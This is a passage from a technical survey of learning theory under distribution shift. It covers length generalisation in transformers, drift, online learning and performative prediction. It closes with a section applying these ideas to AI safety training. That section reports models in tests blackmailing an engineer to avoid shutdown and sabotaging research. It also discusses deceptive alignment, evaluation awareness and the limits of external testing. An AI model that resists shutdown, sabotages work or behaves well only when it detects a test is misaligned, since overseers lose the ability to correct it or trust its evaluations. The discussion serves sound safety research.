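Allowing a small error does not make a guarantee independent of the order of the inputs. Suppose two rules agree on infinitely many inputs and differ on inputs with 20 per cent of the test probability. If the rules agree on the first million inputs, the labels for those inputs cannot distinguish them, so the learner's error is at least 10 per cent when one of the two rules is the correct one. Yang and colleagues prove that every class of more than two rules has this problem if every input has some test probability. A bound for training on short strings and testing on long ones therefore does not apply to, say, training on easy theorems and testing on hard ones.

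Some infinite classes permit a guarantee for every order if the learner sees only inputs with label 1. Suppose each rule outputs 1 on the points of one straight line and 0 elsewhere. Two lines share at most one point, so any two examples identify the line. If inputs with label 0 could also appear, any number of them could come before those two examples.

### A correct rule that the data never confirm

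A learner can settle on the correct rule even when the data never rule out every alternative. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and so on. H contains "always 0" and, for each i, the rule that outputs 1 only at i. The learner puts "always 0" first in its list.

If "always 0" is correct, the learner is right throughout. But after a million zeros, the rule that outputs 1 only at 1,000,001 still fits the data, as do infinitely many others. If one of those rules is correct, the learner is wrong until it sees the input where the rule outputs 1, and right from then on. It ends up with the correct rule in every case, but while it has seen only zeros, the data don't determine whether its current rule is correct.

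The data identify a rule at some level only if a finite set of inputs separates it from every other rule in H. Yang and colleagues show that whether such a set exists depends on H and not on the order of the inputs. Input i separates "1 only at i" from all the other rules, but no finite set separates "always 0" from all the others. The learner finds "always 0" because it prefers that rule, much as a preference for sparse rules settled the choice between "green" and "grue".

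The same learner makes at most one mistake if it has to label each input before seeing the answer. Making few mistakes is therefore not evidence that the data determine the rule.

### Short strings can identify a finite automaton

Length generalisation means learning from short inputs and succeeding on longer ones. Most classes of rules of interest are infinite, so no single training length works for every rule. In *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, Chen, Ma and Li (2025) ask how the required training length grows with the complexity of the correct rule. Their learner sees the labels of all strings up to some length and must label strings of every length correctly.

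A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state, and its final state determines whether it accepts the string. If two automata with at most n states each agree on all strings of up to 2n − 2 symbols (8 symbols for n = 5), they agree on all strings.

To see why, suppose we pool the states of both automata, at most 2n in total, and divide them into accepting and rejecting states. We then split any group whose members can be distinguished by a one-symbol string, then by a two-symbol string, and so on. If strings of some length produce no new split, longer ones won't either, because any two states in the same group lead to states that also share a group after reading the same symbol. Each extra symbol therefore adds at least one group until the splitting stops. There are two groups at the start and at most 2n at the end, so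 the splitting stops by length 2n − 2. If the two starting states are still in the same group, no string distinguishes the automata.

Strings of up to length 7 would not be enough to distinguish all five-state automata. Suppose one automaton accepts strings of length 4, 9, 14 and so on, and another accepts strings of length 4, 8, 12 and so on. Each needs five states. Up to length 7, both accept exactly the strings of length 4, and they first differ at length 8.

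There are 312.5 million ways to build a five-state automaton that reads two symbols, but the labels of the 511 strings of length 8 or less are enough to determine which strings it accepts. The number of strings roughly doubles each time the maximum length increases by one. For 20 states, the bound on length is 38, and there are about 550 billion strings of up to that length.

Chen and colleagues use a learner that returns the simplest rule that fits the data, and they prove that no learner can succeed with shorter training strings in the worst case. If two rules of the permitted complexity agree on all the training strings, any learner will get one of them wrong. The simplest-rule learner doesn't need to be given n, but without an upper limit on n it cannot determine when it has finished, as in the "always 0" example. Finding the simplest rule is also computationally intractable for many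 classes.

### When nobody can compute the training length

Only finitely many rules have complexity at most c, so there is always a finite length such that any two different rules among them disagree on some input no longer than that. However, it may be impossible to compute this length or any upper bound on it. Chen and colleagues prove that a computable bound exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule.

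If a bound on the training length is computable, an algorithm can decide whether two descriptions are equivalent by comparing them on all strings up to that length. Conversely, given an algorithm that decides equivalence, one can list all pairs of descriptions of complexity at most c, discard the equivalent pairs, and try longer and longer strings on each remaining pair until its members differ. The length of the longest string needed is the training length.

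For context-free grammars, no computable formula based on the grammar's size gives a bound on how long the training strings have to be. These grammars are sets of replacement rules that generate strings such as balanced brackets, and no algorithm can decide whether two of them generate the same strings. A learner that goes through a list of grammars still eventually finds the correct one.

### Programs that count

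Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, are harder to analyse directly. Researchers often study C-RASP instead, a programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Transformers can do this kind of counting through attention, the step in which each position combines information from earlier positions.

The simplest programs that Chen and colleagues study have one layer. They accept a string of n bits, k of which are 1s, if

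ak − bn − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. Training strings of length of order T² are enough to identify such a program. Two different programs can agree for some time. With T = 10, the conditions 9k − 8n > 10 and 10k − 9n > 10 give the same answer on every string of up to 19 bits. They first differ at 20 bits, on strings with a single 0.

In the two-layer programs, each of K "heads" checks at every position whether the share of 1s so far exceeds a threshold. The second layer then compares a weighted count of the results with the length of the string. The bound for these programs is T raised to a power of order K. The proof describes each string by the fraction of positions at which each head's condition holds, so each program becomes a linear inequality in those fractions. If two programs differ, the region where only one of their inequalities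 holds cannot be arbitrarily small, because the coefficients are whole numbers of limited size, so some string of bounded length falls inside it.

These two-layer programs leave out added constants, which C-RASP normally allows. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that with constants there is no computable bound, even for two layers. Their proof uses strings to represent multiplication. For example, a string made of three a's followed by two blocks, each with one b and three c's, has three a's, two b's and 3 × 2 = 6 c's in total. With some marker symbols added to the string, a two-layer program can check this pattern for any pair of numbers.

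A program that combines such patterns can accept exactly the strings that represent a whole-number solution of a given polynomial equation. It differs from the program that rejects every string only if the equation has a solution, and no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether it has one.

The result applies to transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. Real computers round, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that the required length is then computable but can be exponential in the size of the transformer. For example, a one-layer transformer with 16-bit precision can accept exactly the strings with at least 65,536 a's, so on all shorter strings it gives the same answers as a transformer that rejects everything.

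*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also proves that two fixed-precision transformers that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree on every string, and it derives bounds for learners that see only a sample of the strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) obtains a polynomial bound by measuring the length of strings after compression. By this measure, a string of 65,536 a's is short because it can be written as "a, repeated 65,536 times". The measure helps only if the training data include such long, repetitive strings.

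### Which tasks transformers extend to longer inputs

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask which rules an idealised form of training would extend to longer strings. For each n, their procedure considers the transformers that can read up to n symbols and are right on all strings of up to n/2 symbols, and picks one that nearly minimises a penalty on depth, precision, the size of the parameters and attention between distant positions.

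The guarantee applies if one idealised transformer can compute the rule at every length, using a symbol's position only in periodic or local ways. The chosen transformers are then correct on all strings of up to n symbols once n is large enough. This is because the penalty stays bounded, so the procedure chooses among only finitely many underlying algorithms. Each wrong algorithm fails at some length, so the procedure discards it, just as the learner with a list of rules discards the wrong ones. The theorem gives no bound on how large n must be.

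Every task with a suitable C-RASP program meets the condition, including deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, checking whether brackets are balanced and copying a string in which no symbol repeats. Huang and colleagues prove that copying arbitrary strings and adding n-digit numbers do not meet it. An idealised transformer of this kind can carry information from the first half of an input to the second only through a summary whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000, but the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, so the summary is too small for long enough strings.

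They tested the predictions on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that some finite automaton recognises. The transformers were trained by gradient descent on inputs of length up to 50. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. At lengths from 101 to 150, the transformers succeeded on the 13 and failed on the four.

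This is strong evidence that C-RASP predicts success over that range. But Huang and colleagues chose the training settings partly by accuracy on strings of length up to 100, so a user with only short strings might do worse. They also scored strictly, counting a whole string as wrong if any step was wrong.

One of the four failures shows that gradient descent can miss a rule that short strings are enough to identify. The language consists of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is b. An automaton needs only two states to recognise it, so the 13 strings of up to two symbols identify the rule among automata with at most two states. A learner that returns the smallest automaton fitting those strings would find the rule. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols did not learn a rule that worked at 150.

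A transformer can represent the correct rule at these lengths. *Born a Transformer – Always a Transformer?* (2025) likewise describes a set of tasks that transformers can express in principle, though how well they extend to longer inputs varies widely between tasks. Automata and transformers also differ in which rules count as simple. The shortest automaton that fits the strings is the correct one, but a network trained by gradient descent may favour another rule that fits equally well up to length 50.

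The theory does not rule out success over a limited range on tasks without a C-RASP program. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with up to 3 billion parameters learned 15-digit addition but could not add 20-digit numbers. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, generalised to 60 digits.

Even on tasks where transformers generalise well to longer strings, accuracy eventually declines as length increases. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest that this is partly because a learner may need impractically long strings to identify the rule. That is plausible for complicated rules, but a learner that prefers simple programs needs only short strings to identify a simple rule, such as whether a string has more a's than b's. A decline on such a task therefore suggests that training does not find the simplest program, or only approximates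 it.

### New tasks described by examples

Whole tasks can also lie outside the training region. In-context learning is when a trained transformer uses labelled examples of a new task in its input to predict the next label, without any change to its parameters. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on part of a space of linear tasks and tested them on the rest.

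Each task is a vector w on the sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions, and the label of an input x is the dot product of w and x. Training tasks come from a cap of the sphere, which contains all points within an angle φ of the cap's centre. At φ = 180° the cap is the whole sphere. Each sequence given to the transformer contains up to 50 examples of one task.

Without noise, ten examples are almost always enough to identify the task, and ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear rule, finds it. If the transformer fails, the cause is therefore what it learned in training rather than a lack of information.

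When φ was below about 120°, the transformers did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above that, they did about equally well across the whole sphere, even on tasks almost opposite the cap's centre. Goddard and colleagues found similar transitions in other settings. They varied φ in steps of 15°, so the thresholds are approximate.

| Type of task | Threshold for φ |
|---|---|
| Linear, without noise | 120° |
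| Linear, with noise of variance 0.25 | 135° |
| Classification with two labels | 135° |
| Small nonlinear network, all parameters drawn from one sphere | 60° |
| Small nonlinear network, each layer's parameters drawn from a separate sphere | 135° |

In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94 per cent of the sphere, and a cap of 135° covers more than 99 per cent. Coverage alone does not explain the threshold, however, because in three dimensions a cap of 120° covers only 75 per cent of the sphere and the threshold was still about 120°. The threshold also stayed the same for transformers with two, three and ten layers. Goddard and colleagues measured these thresholds but have no theory that predicts them.

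A learner that was optimal for the training tasks would fail on tasks outside the cap, because it would give them no probability. At best, it would choose the training task closest to the new one. With a cap of 120° and a new task 175° from its centre, the closest training task is 55° away, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.85. The transformers had almost no error on this task, so they succeeded because gradient descent had not found the optimal predictor for the training tasks.

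Transformers trained on small caps specialised. Given only a few examples of a task inside the cap, they beat least squares because they had learned which tasks were likely. Those trained on large caps performed about as well as least squares.

The number of distinct training tasks matters as well as their range. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 models on between 4 and 2,048 tasks. When the training tasks were few and spread over a large cap, the transformers fitted them but failed on new tasks, even inside the cap. Training on a wide range of tasks does not ensure generalisation to every shift. Goddard and colleagues cite work by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on linear tasks at right angles to all those in training.

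## Distributions that change while the learner is in use

Many learners keep receiving labels while in use. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and users correct a spam filter's mistakes. These labels come from the new distribution, so they can replace some of the assumptions a learner needs if it trains only once, before the shift. How much they help depends on how fast the data change and how harmful an occasional mistake is.

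### Gradual drift

Suppose the learner receives one labelled example per time step, drawn independently from a distribution that may change between steps. The drift rate Δ is the largest total variation distance between consecutive distributions, so no event's probability changes by more than Δ in one step. At each step, the learner must return a predictor that is nearly as accurate on the current distribution as the best one in H.

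Helmbold and Long, Bartlett and others studied this problem in the early 1990s. The standard method is to train on the m most recent examples and discard the rest. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, give its excess error over the best predictor in H as being of order

√(d/m) + mΔ,

where d is the VC dimension of H. The first term is the usual sampling error. The second term arises because an example that is m steps old comes from a distribution up to mΔ away from the current one, so a predictor's error on the two can differ by that much.

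A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal when m^(3/2) = √d/Δ, which gives

m = (d/Δ²)^(1/3),

and each term is then (dΔ)^(1/3). The sum is smallest at a somewhat shorter window, but only about 6 per cent smaller.

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.000001, the window is about 21,500 examples and each term is about 0.02. Training on the last million examples would reduce the sampling term to 0.003 but raise the drift term to 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. The error bound scales with the cube root of the drift rate, so halving the bound requires drift eight times slower.

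No learner can improve on (dΔ)^(1/3) in general, except by a constant factor. For example, suppose labels are fair coin flips until the probability of label 1 starts to rise or fall by a millionth per step. After 5,000 steps it is 0.505 or 0.495. A learner that knows when the change began and has seen all 5,000 labels still guesses the direction wrong about 34 per cent of the time, and a wrong guess lowers its accuracy by 1 percentage point. Labels from before the change do not help, because they contain no information about the direction.

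If, at each step, some predictor in H makes no errors, the best possible error falls to order (dΔ)^(1/2) (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026, *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*). The sampling error is then of order d/m instead of √(d/m), so the best window is about √(d/Δ) examples. In the example, this is about 3,200, with an error term of 0.003.

### When the drift rate is unknown

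Choosing the window this way requires knowing Δ, which the learner cannot estimate from only one example per distribution. Mazzetto and Upfal showed that the learner can choose a good window without estimating the drift. Their algorithm starts with a window containing only the latest example. When the window holds r examples, the algorithm compares every predictor's error on them with its error on the latest 2r. If sampling error could explain the largest difference, it doubles the window. Otherwise the distribution must have changed noticeably within the last 2r steps, and the algorithm stops at r.

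Up to a constant factor and a very slowly growing term, the result is as good as if the learner had known the best window. It can also be better than the formula with a known Δ. If the distribution alternates between two versions that are Δ apart, the formula still includes a drift of mΔ, although no past distribution is more than Δ from the current one. The adaptive guarantee depends on the actual distance, so it permits a much longer window.

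However, the proof multiplies the sampling term by a constant factor of 21, which raises the best total in the example from about 0.04 to about 0.3. The comparison between windows can also be hard to compute. Later work applies adaptive windows to other tasks. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) uses them to produce ranges of likely outcomes instead of single predictions. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) also estimates the sampling error from the data, which can give tighter bounds.

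All these window methods for classification search for the predictor with the fewest errors in the window, which takes exponential time in general. Ma and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for halfspaces with a margin when each label is flipped with a probability that may vary between inputs but is at most η. Its error is at most η plus a term that grows as Δ^(1/3), whereas a learner with unlimited computation can achieve an excess error that grows as Δ^(1/2). For Δ = 0.000001, Δ^(1/3) is 0.01 and Δ^(1/2) is 0.001. Ma and colleagues also give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do better than Δ^(1/3), but this evidence depends on an unproved conjecture about a restricted family of algorithms.

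### Which processes allow learning at all

A drift bound excludes sudden changes. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) drops this bound and asks which sequences of inputs allow at least one learner to succeed in the long run. The inputs X₁, X₂, … may come from any random process, and one fixed rule f labels them all. No hypothesis class restricts f, which can be any rule that meets a technical condition. A learner succeeds on a process if, for every such f, its long-run average error tends to 0 with probability 1.

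Which changes a learner can be guaranteed to handle depends on what data it learns from. An inductive learner trains on the first n labelled inputs and then keeps its predictor fixed. A self-adaptive learner also stops receiving labels after n inputs, but it continues to learn from unlabelled ones. For both, the long-run average error must tend to 0 as n grows. An online learner sees every label after predicting it.

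For the first two settings, let share(A) be the long-run fraction of inputs that fall in a set A, or the highest level to which this fraction keeps returning if it never settles. Learning is possible exactly when, for all sets A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … with no point in common,

E[share(A_k)] → 0 as k → ∞.

The inputs must not keep moving into regions that no earlier input has reached. Any i.i.d. process meets this condition, and so does a process that alternates between two points in blocks that triple in length, even though the fraction of inputs at each point never converges.

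The sequence 1, 2, 3, … violates the condition. If A_k is the set of all numbers from k upwards, no number belongs to every A_k, but share(A_k) is 1 for every k. No learner can succeed on this sequence, even if it keeps receiving labels, because every input is new and f can give it either label.

Continuing to receive labels does help on a slower sequence, in which 1 occurs twice, 2 four times, 3 eight times and so on. The first million inputs include only 19 different numbers, so an online learner that memorises labels makes at most 19 mistakes on them. Without further labels, a learner eventually faces only numbers whose labels it has never seen.

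For online learning, Hanneke proved a weaker condition necessary. For all sets A₁, A₂, … that do not overlap, it requires

(number of sets A_k visited by time T)/T → 0 with probability 1.

Suppose f gives each set a label chosen by a coin flip. The learner has a 50 per cent chance of a mistake on its first visit to each set. If first visits make up a fixed fraction of all steps, its average error cannot tend to 0.

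Hanneke also asked whether a single learner can succeed on every process on which some learner succeeds. *Open Problem* (Hanneke, 2021) offered $5,000 for an answer in the online setting and $1,000 for settling whether the online condition is also sufficient. *Universal Online Learning with Bounded Loss* (2021) reduced the first question to classification with two labels, and *Universal Online Learning* (Blanchard, 2022) answered yes to both questions.

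| Setting | Processes that allow learning | Does one learner succeed on all of them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | Those that meet the first condition | Only if the set of possible inputs is countable |
| Self-adaptive | Those that meet the first condition | Yes |
| Online | Those that meet the second condition | Yes |

Blanchard's learner uses the nearest-neighbour rule but deletes an example once it has been the nearest neighbour twice. The ordinary rule fails on some learnable processes because a few misleading examples can be the nearest neighbours of an unlimited number of later inputs. Deleting examples limits how many errors each one can cause.

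These results assume that the loss from a single error is bounded. If the labels are numbers and errors can be arbitrarily large, learning is possible only when the process produces finitely many different inputs, and *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) shows that memorising them is then enough.

The guarantee is broad, but it sets no time by which the error must be small. If inputs are spread evenly over N points with arbitrary labels, a learner needs on the order of N labels to make the error small, and N can be arbitrarily large. Hanneke also proved that no statistical test can reliably determine whether a process allows learning, so a user has to assume that it does.

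The rule f must also stay fixed, which excludes most cases of concept shift. Adding the date to each input would make a changing rule fixed, but the online condition would then fail because the input at every time step would be in a new set. A learner with changing labels therefore still needs an assumption such as a drift bound.

### Counting mistakes on an arbitrary sequence

Classical online learning assumes that the correct rule belongs to H but does not restrict the inputs. An adversary chooses each input after seeing the learner's earlier predictions, and the learner is judged by how many mistakes the adversary can force.

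*Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) describes the answer with mistake trees. Each branching point is an input, with one branch for each label. The Littlestone dimension L of H is the depth of the largest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some predictor in H. An adversary can force L mistakes from any deterministic learner by following this tree downwards and declaring each prediction wrong.

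A learner can also guarantee at most L mistakes. It keeps the predictors that fit all labels so far and divides them by the label they give the new input. It then predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension L, because joining their trees under the new input would make a tree of depth L + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining predictors by at least 1.

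The 1,000 thresholds in the first section have Littlestone dimension 9, because each level of the tree can halve the remaining candidates and 1,000 lies between 2⁹ and 2¹⁰. Training data below 0.5 cannot locate the true threshold of 0.7, however much of it there is, but a learner that sees each label after predicting it can limit itself to nine mistakes on any sequence.

If the threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, the Littlestone dimension L is infinite. The adversary presents the midpoint of the interval that still contains the threshold, declares the learner's prediction wrong, and continues with the half consistent with that answer. The interval can always be halved again, so the learner can be wrong at every step. More generally, a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains arbitrarily long sequences of predictors that behave like thresholds.

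After 20 steps, however, the adversary's inputs differ by about a millionth, and few real sequences would have inputs that close together. Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy (2025), in *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification*, therefore compare the learner with predictors that must label everything within a distance γ of each input correctly. For thresholds with γ = 0.001, their bound allows the learner about 2,700 more mistakes than the best such predictor over a million steps, or 0.27 per cent of the steps. They also describe an alternative where each input comes from a distribution whose density is at most 1/σ times that of a known one. This condition resembles a weight ratio of at least σ, and under it VC dimension can again replace Littlestone dimension.

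If no predictor in H is perfect, the usual measure is regret, which is the learner's number of mistakes minus that of the best fixed predictor in H. According to *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023), the best achievable regret over T steps is of order √(LT), up to logarithmic factors. An explicit bound in *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) is

√(2LT·ln(eT/L)).

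For L = 9 and a million steps, this is about 15,000 mistakes, or 1.5 per cent of steps. If the learner may abstain and each abstention counts as 0.4 mistakes, a second bound in the same paper limits the regret to about 280.

A learner can have low regret and still make many errors. If the correct labels reverse halfway through, each of the two constant predictors may be wrong half the time, and a learner that is also wrong half the time has no regret relative to them.

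A bound on total mistakes also does not limit when they occur. An adversary can show only inputs below 0.5 for a million steps, while a learner that always answers 0 is right, and then force mistakes with inputs above 0.5. The drift bound, by contrast, limits the probability of error at each step. A bound on the total is useful when each mistake does little harm, but it is a weak reason to rely on online training for safety if a single mistake could be disastrous.

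### Data that respond to the predictor

The mistake bound holds even if the inputs depend on earlier predictions, but the correct rule must stay the same. In performative prediction, a prediction can change the label being predicted. For example, a pessimistic prognosis may cause stress that worsens a patient's disease.

Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, ask when a learner can prepare for the shift its predictor will cause, using only data from before deployment. The learner knows how people respond to predictions but not the original data distribution. It must return a predictor whose error, on the distribution that the predictor causes, is within ε of the best achievable in H.

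In their main model, a prediction changes the label probability linearly. If p is the original probability of label 1 for an input, the new probability is a₁p + a₂ when the predictor outputs 1 and a₃p + a₄ when it outputs the other label. Suppose a pessimistic prognosis raises the probability that a disease progresses from p to 0.6p + 0.4, while an optimistic one leaves it at p. A pessimistic prognosis is then wrong with probability 0.6(1 − p), and an optimistic one with probability p.

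The learner can estimate both from the original data. It counts 0.6 of an error for each pessimistic prognosis given to a patient who recovered, and a full error for each optimistic prognosis given to a patient whose disease progressed. The average count per patient is an unbiased estimate of the error after deployment, so i.i.d. theory applies. Kirev and colleagues prove that every class that is agnostically PAC learnable without performative effects remains learnable under any known linear response.

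They extend the result to responses that also change the inputs, provided that no combination of input and label becomes more than M times as likely and that the change at each input depends only on the prediction for that input. The second condition is restrictive. Kirev and colleagues use traffic forecasts as an example of the linear model, but whether a road becomes busy also depends on the forecasts for other roads.

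Knowing the response is essential. If the learner knows each of the four constants only to within an interval, and the interval lengths add up to s, it cannot guarantee an excess error below s/4, however much data it has. If it uses the midpoints of the intervals, its excess error is at most s plus sampling error. For s = 0.2, the best guarantee is therefore between 5 and 20 per cent.

Retraining after each response does not always work either. In one experiment on credit data, Kirev and colleagues simulated a response in which predicting 1 lowered the probability of label 1 from p to 0.8p, and predicting 0 raised it to 0.48p + 0.52. Repeated retraining alternated between two predictors without converging. After a prediction of 0, the probability of label 1 is always above one half, so retraining changes the prediction to 1. If p is below 0.625, the probability then falls below one half,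 and the next round changes the prediction back to 0.

Low error after deployment can also be a bad objective. For a patient with p = 0.4 in the example above, an optimistic prognosis is wrong 40 per cent of the time and a pessimistic one 36 per cent. The pessimistic prognosis is more accurate, but it raises the probability that the disease progresses from 40 to 64 per cent. In the experiments with the strongest effects, the method reached accuracies of up to 100 per cent by predicting labels that the predictions made certain.

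## Safety training of AI models that must hold in deployment

Safety training, also called alignment training, is the part of a language model's training that aims to prevent harmful behaviour. The model learns how to behave from a limited set of situations, and people then use it in others. The earlier definitions apply if an input is everything the model receives, such as a conversation, files and a list of tools, and an error is any action the developer would reject. Q is then the distribution of situations in training and testing, and P is the distribution in deployment.

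The shift between safety training and deployment can be large. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, the vast majority of the safety data was ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. Later tests put the models in fictional workplaces where they could act on their own, and they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that safety training had left a gap, which the models filled with what they had learned from general text, probably including science fiction about AI.

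### What a developer can check

Developers can look for such gaps by comparing records of real use with the training data, which finds common situations that training missed but not rare ones. If a kind of situation makes up one in a million requests, a sample of 100,000 requests has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no example of it. Other gaps are deliberate. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls contexts in which an AI system could successfully go rogue "dangerous inputs", and his plan starts with good behaviour on safe inputs. If training and testing leave out dangerous inputs, the weight ratio for them is 0.

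The discrepancy is unlikely to be small, because a large neural network can represent many rules that agree in tests but disagree in deployment. Suppose the network can distinguish real situations from tests with 10 per cent error on an equal mixture of the two. If H contains both "always behave well" and "behave well unless the situation looks real", the discrepancy is at least 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. Even if λ is 0, the bound allows a model with perfect test results to misbehave in 80 per cent of real situations.

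The guarantees for new domains hold only if the training domains are drawn at random from a known population. Kutasov and colleagues mainly used three tests, which gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. People designed these tests, so they are not a random sample of all kinds of temptation. Even if they were, a model that fails on 20 per cent of kinds would still pass all three about half the time.

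Sparse dependence is easier to test, because a tester can change a feature that should not matter and check whether the model's behaviour changes. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The correct rule does not depend on the name, so the model had learned a different rule. But testers cannot vary whether a situation is real, since every situation they construct is a test.

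Abstention does not solve this problem. A PQ learner abstains where rules that fit the training data disagree. If one of those rules is "behave well only in tests", the learner has to abstain in nearly every situation that is recognisably real.

### When a model can tell tests from real use

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Aaronson and colleagues connect their work to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training to pursue other goals later. They imagine an AI trained on millions of examples of moral behaviour, which may have learned either "be moral" or "pretend to be moral while being trained". If the AI can tell training from deployment, they write, no external probe during training can distinguish between these two rules. The problem has the same structure as the XOR rule for cats and dogs, with deployment in place of the yellow pixel.

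The impossibility argument for two labellings makes this precise if we treat the tester as the learner. The unknown rule is the one the trained model follows, even if the developer knows what good behaviour is, and the tester sees the model's outputs only in tests.

This proves that test behaviour alone cannot show whether a model has learned the deceptive rule, but not that training is likely to produce that rule. A preference for sparse rules would make it less likely, because the deceptive rule uses one more feature. However, nobody has shown that language model training has this preference, or that "be moral" depends on only a few features. The argument also holds only if the model recognises tests perfectly.

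If a model can't always tell tests from real situations, enough tests can reveal misbehaviour that depends on the difference. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real, which happens in 20 per cent of real situations and, by mistake, in 1 of every 10,000 tests. The weight ratio for these situations is 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. A thousand tests would have about a 90 per cent chance of revealing no failures, but about 46,000 would have a 99 per cent chance of revealing at least one. More realistic tests reduce the number required.

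### How often models recognise tests

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, partly by examining the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company's November report on Claude Mythos 5.2 scores each transcript of an automated audit from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

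These figures do not show that the models would have misbehaved in real use. As cheema objects, the report's wording is unclear, and it gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes behaviour or in which direction. A model that recognised every test but behaved the same way anyway would pose no problem for testing. In its constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should act and why, Anthropic asks for this consistency.

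If an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no misbehaviour, the failure rate in situations like those audited is below 0.3 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Discarding 43 per cent of the transcripts raises this limit only to about 0.5 per cent. The bigger problem is that the remaining transcripts may mostly show ordinary situations, in which little was at stake and nothing suggested to the model that it was being tested.

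In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

The argument about deceptive alignment covers only external probes, so measurements inside the model might avoid the problem it describes. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises such measurements. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to.

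### How far safety training carries over

Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training data by fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on each and averaging its rate of misbehaviour over the three tests. Anthropic pretrained this model before the blackmail scenario became public, so the scenario could not have been in its pretraining data. The amounts of data are in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

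| Added training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with good actions and reasons for them | 29 million | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting nearly the same temptation as in the tests lowered the misbehaviour rate by only a third. Adding reasons to these near-copies made them far more effective on the tests, but training on near-copies did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit that covered more kinds of failure. Another dataset had the model advise users who faced a dilemma, although in the tests the model itself has to act. Training on this advice data matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting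 model also had the best overall score for misbehaviour in the audit.

Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on near-copies of the test scenarios, had a blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model Anthropic trained with the newer methods. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore make the test less informative without making the model much safer.

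The advice data and the near-copies were produced by different procedures, so the comparison does not show that distance from the test makes training data effective. Claude rewrote each answer in the advice data to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no added data, so the quality of the answers made a large difference.

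In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that behave well, instead of chats demonstrating the desired behaviour. None of this material was written to target the tests, but the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers. The researchers do not fully understand why documents work better than chats, and they say that a rate of 0 per cent on their tests does not guarantee safety.

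Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that safety data do not determine which rule a model learns. They trained models on documents about the intended behaviour before training them on the usual demonstrations. Two models trained on identical demonstrations could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had seen first. Developers can therefore use such documents to influence what a model learns from demonstrations.

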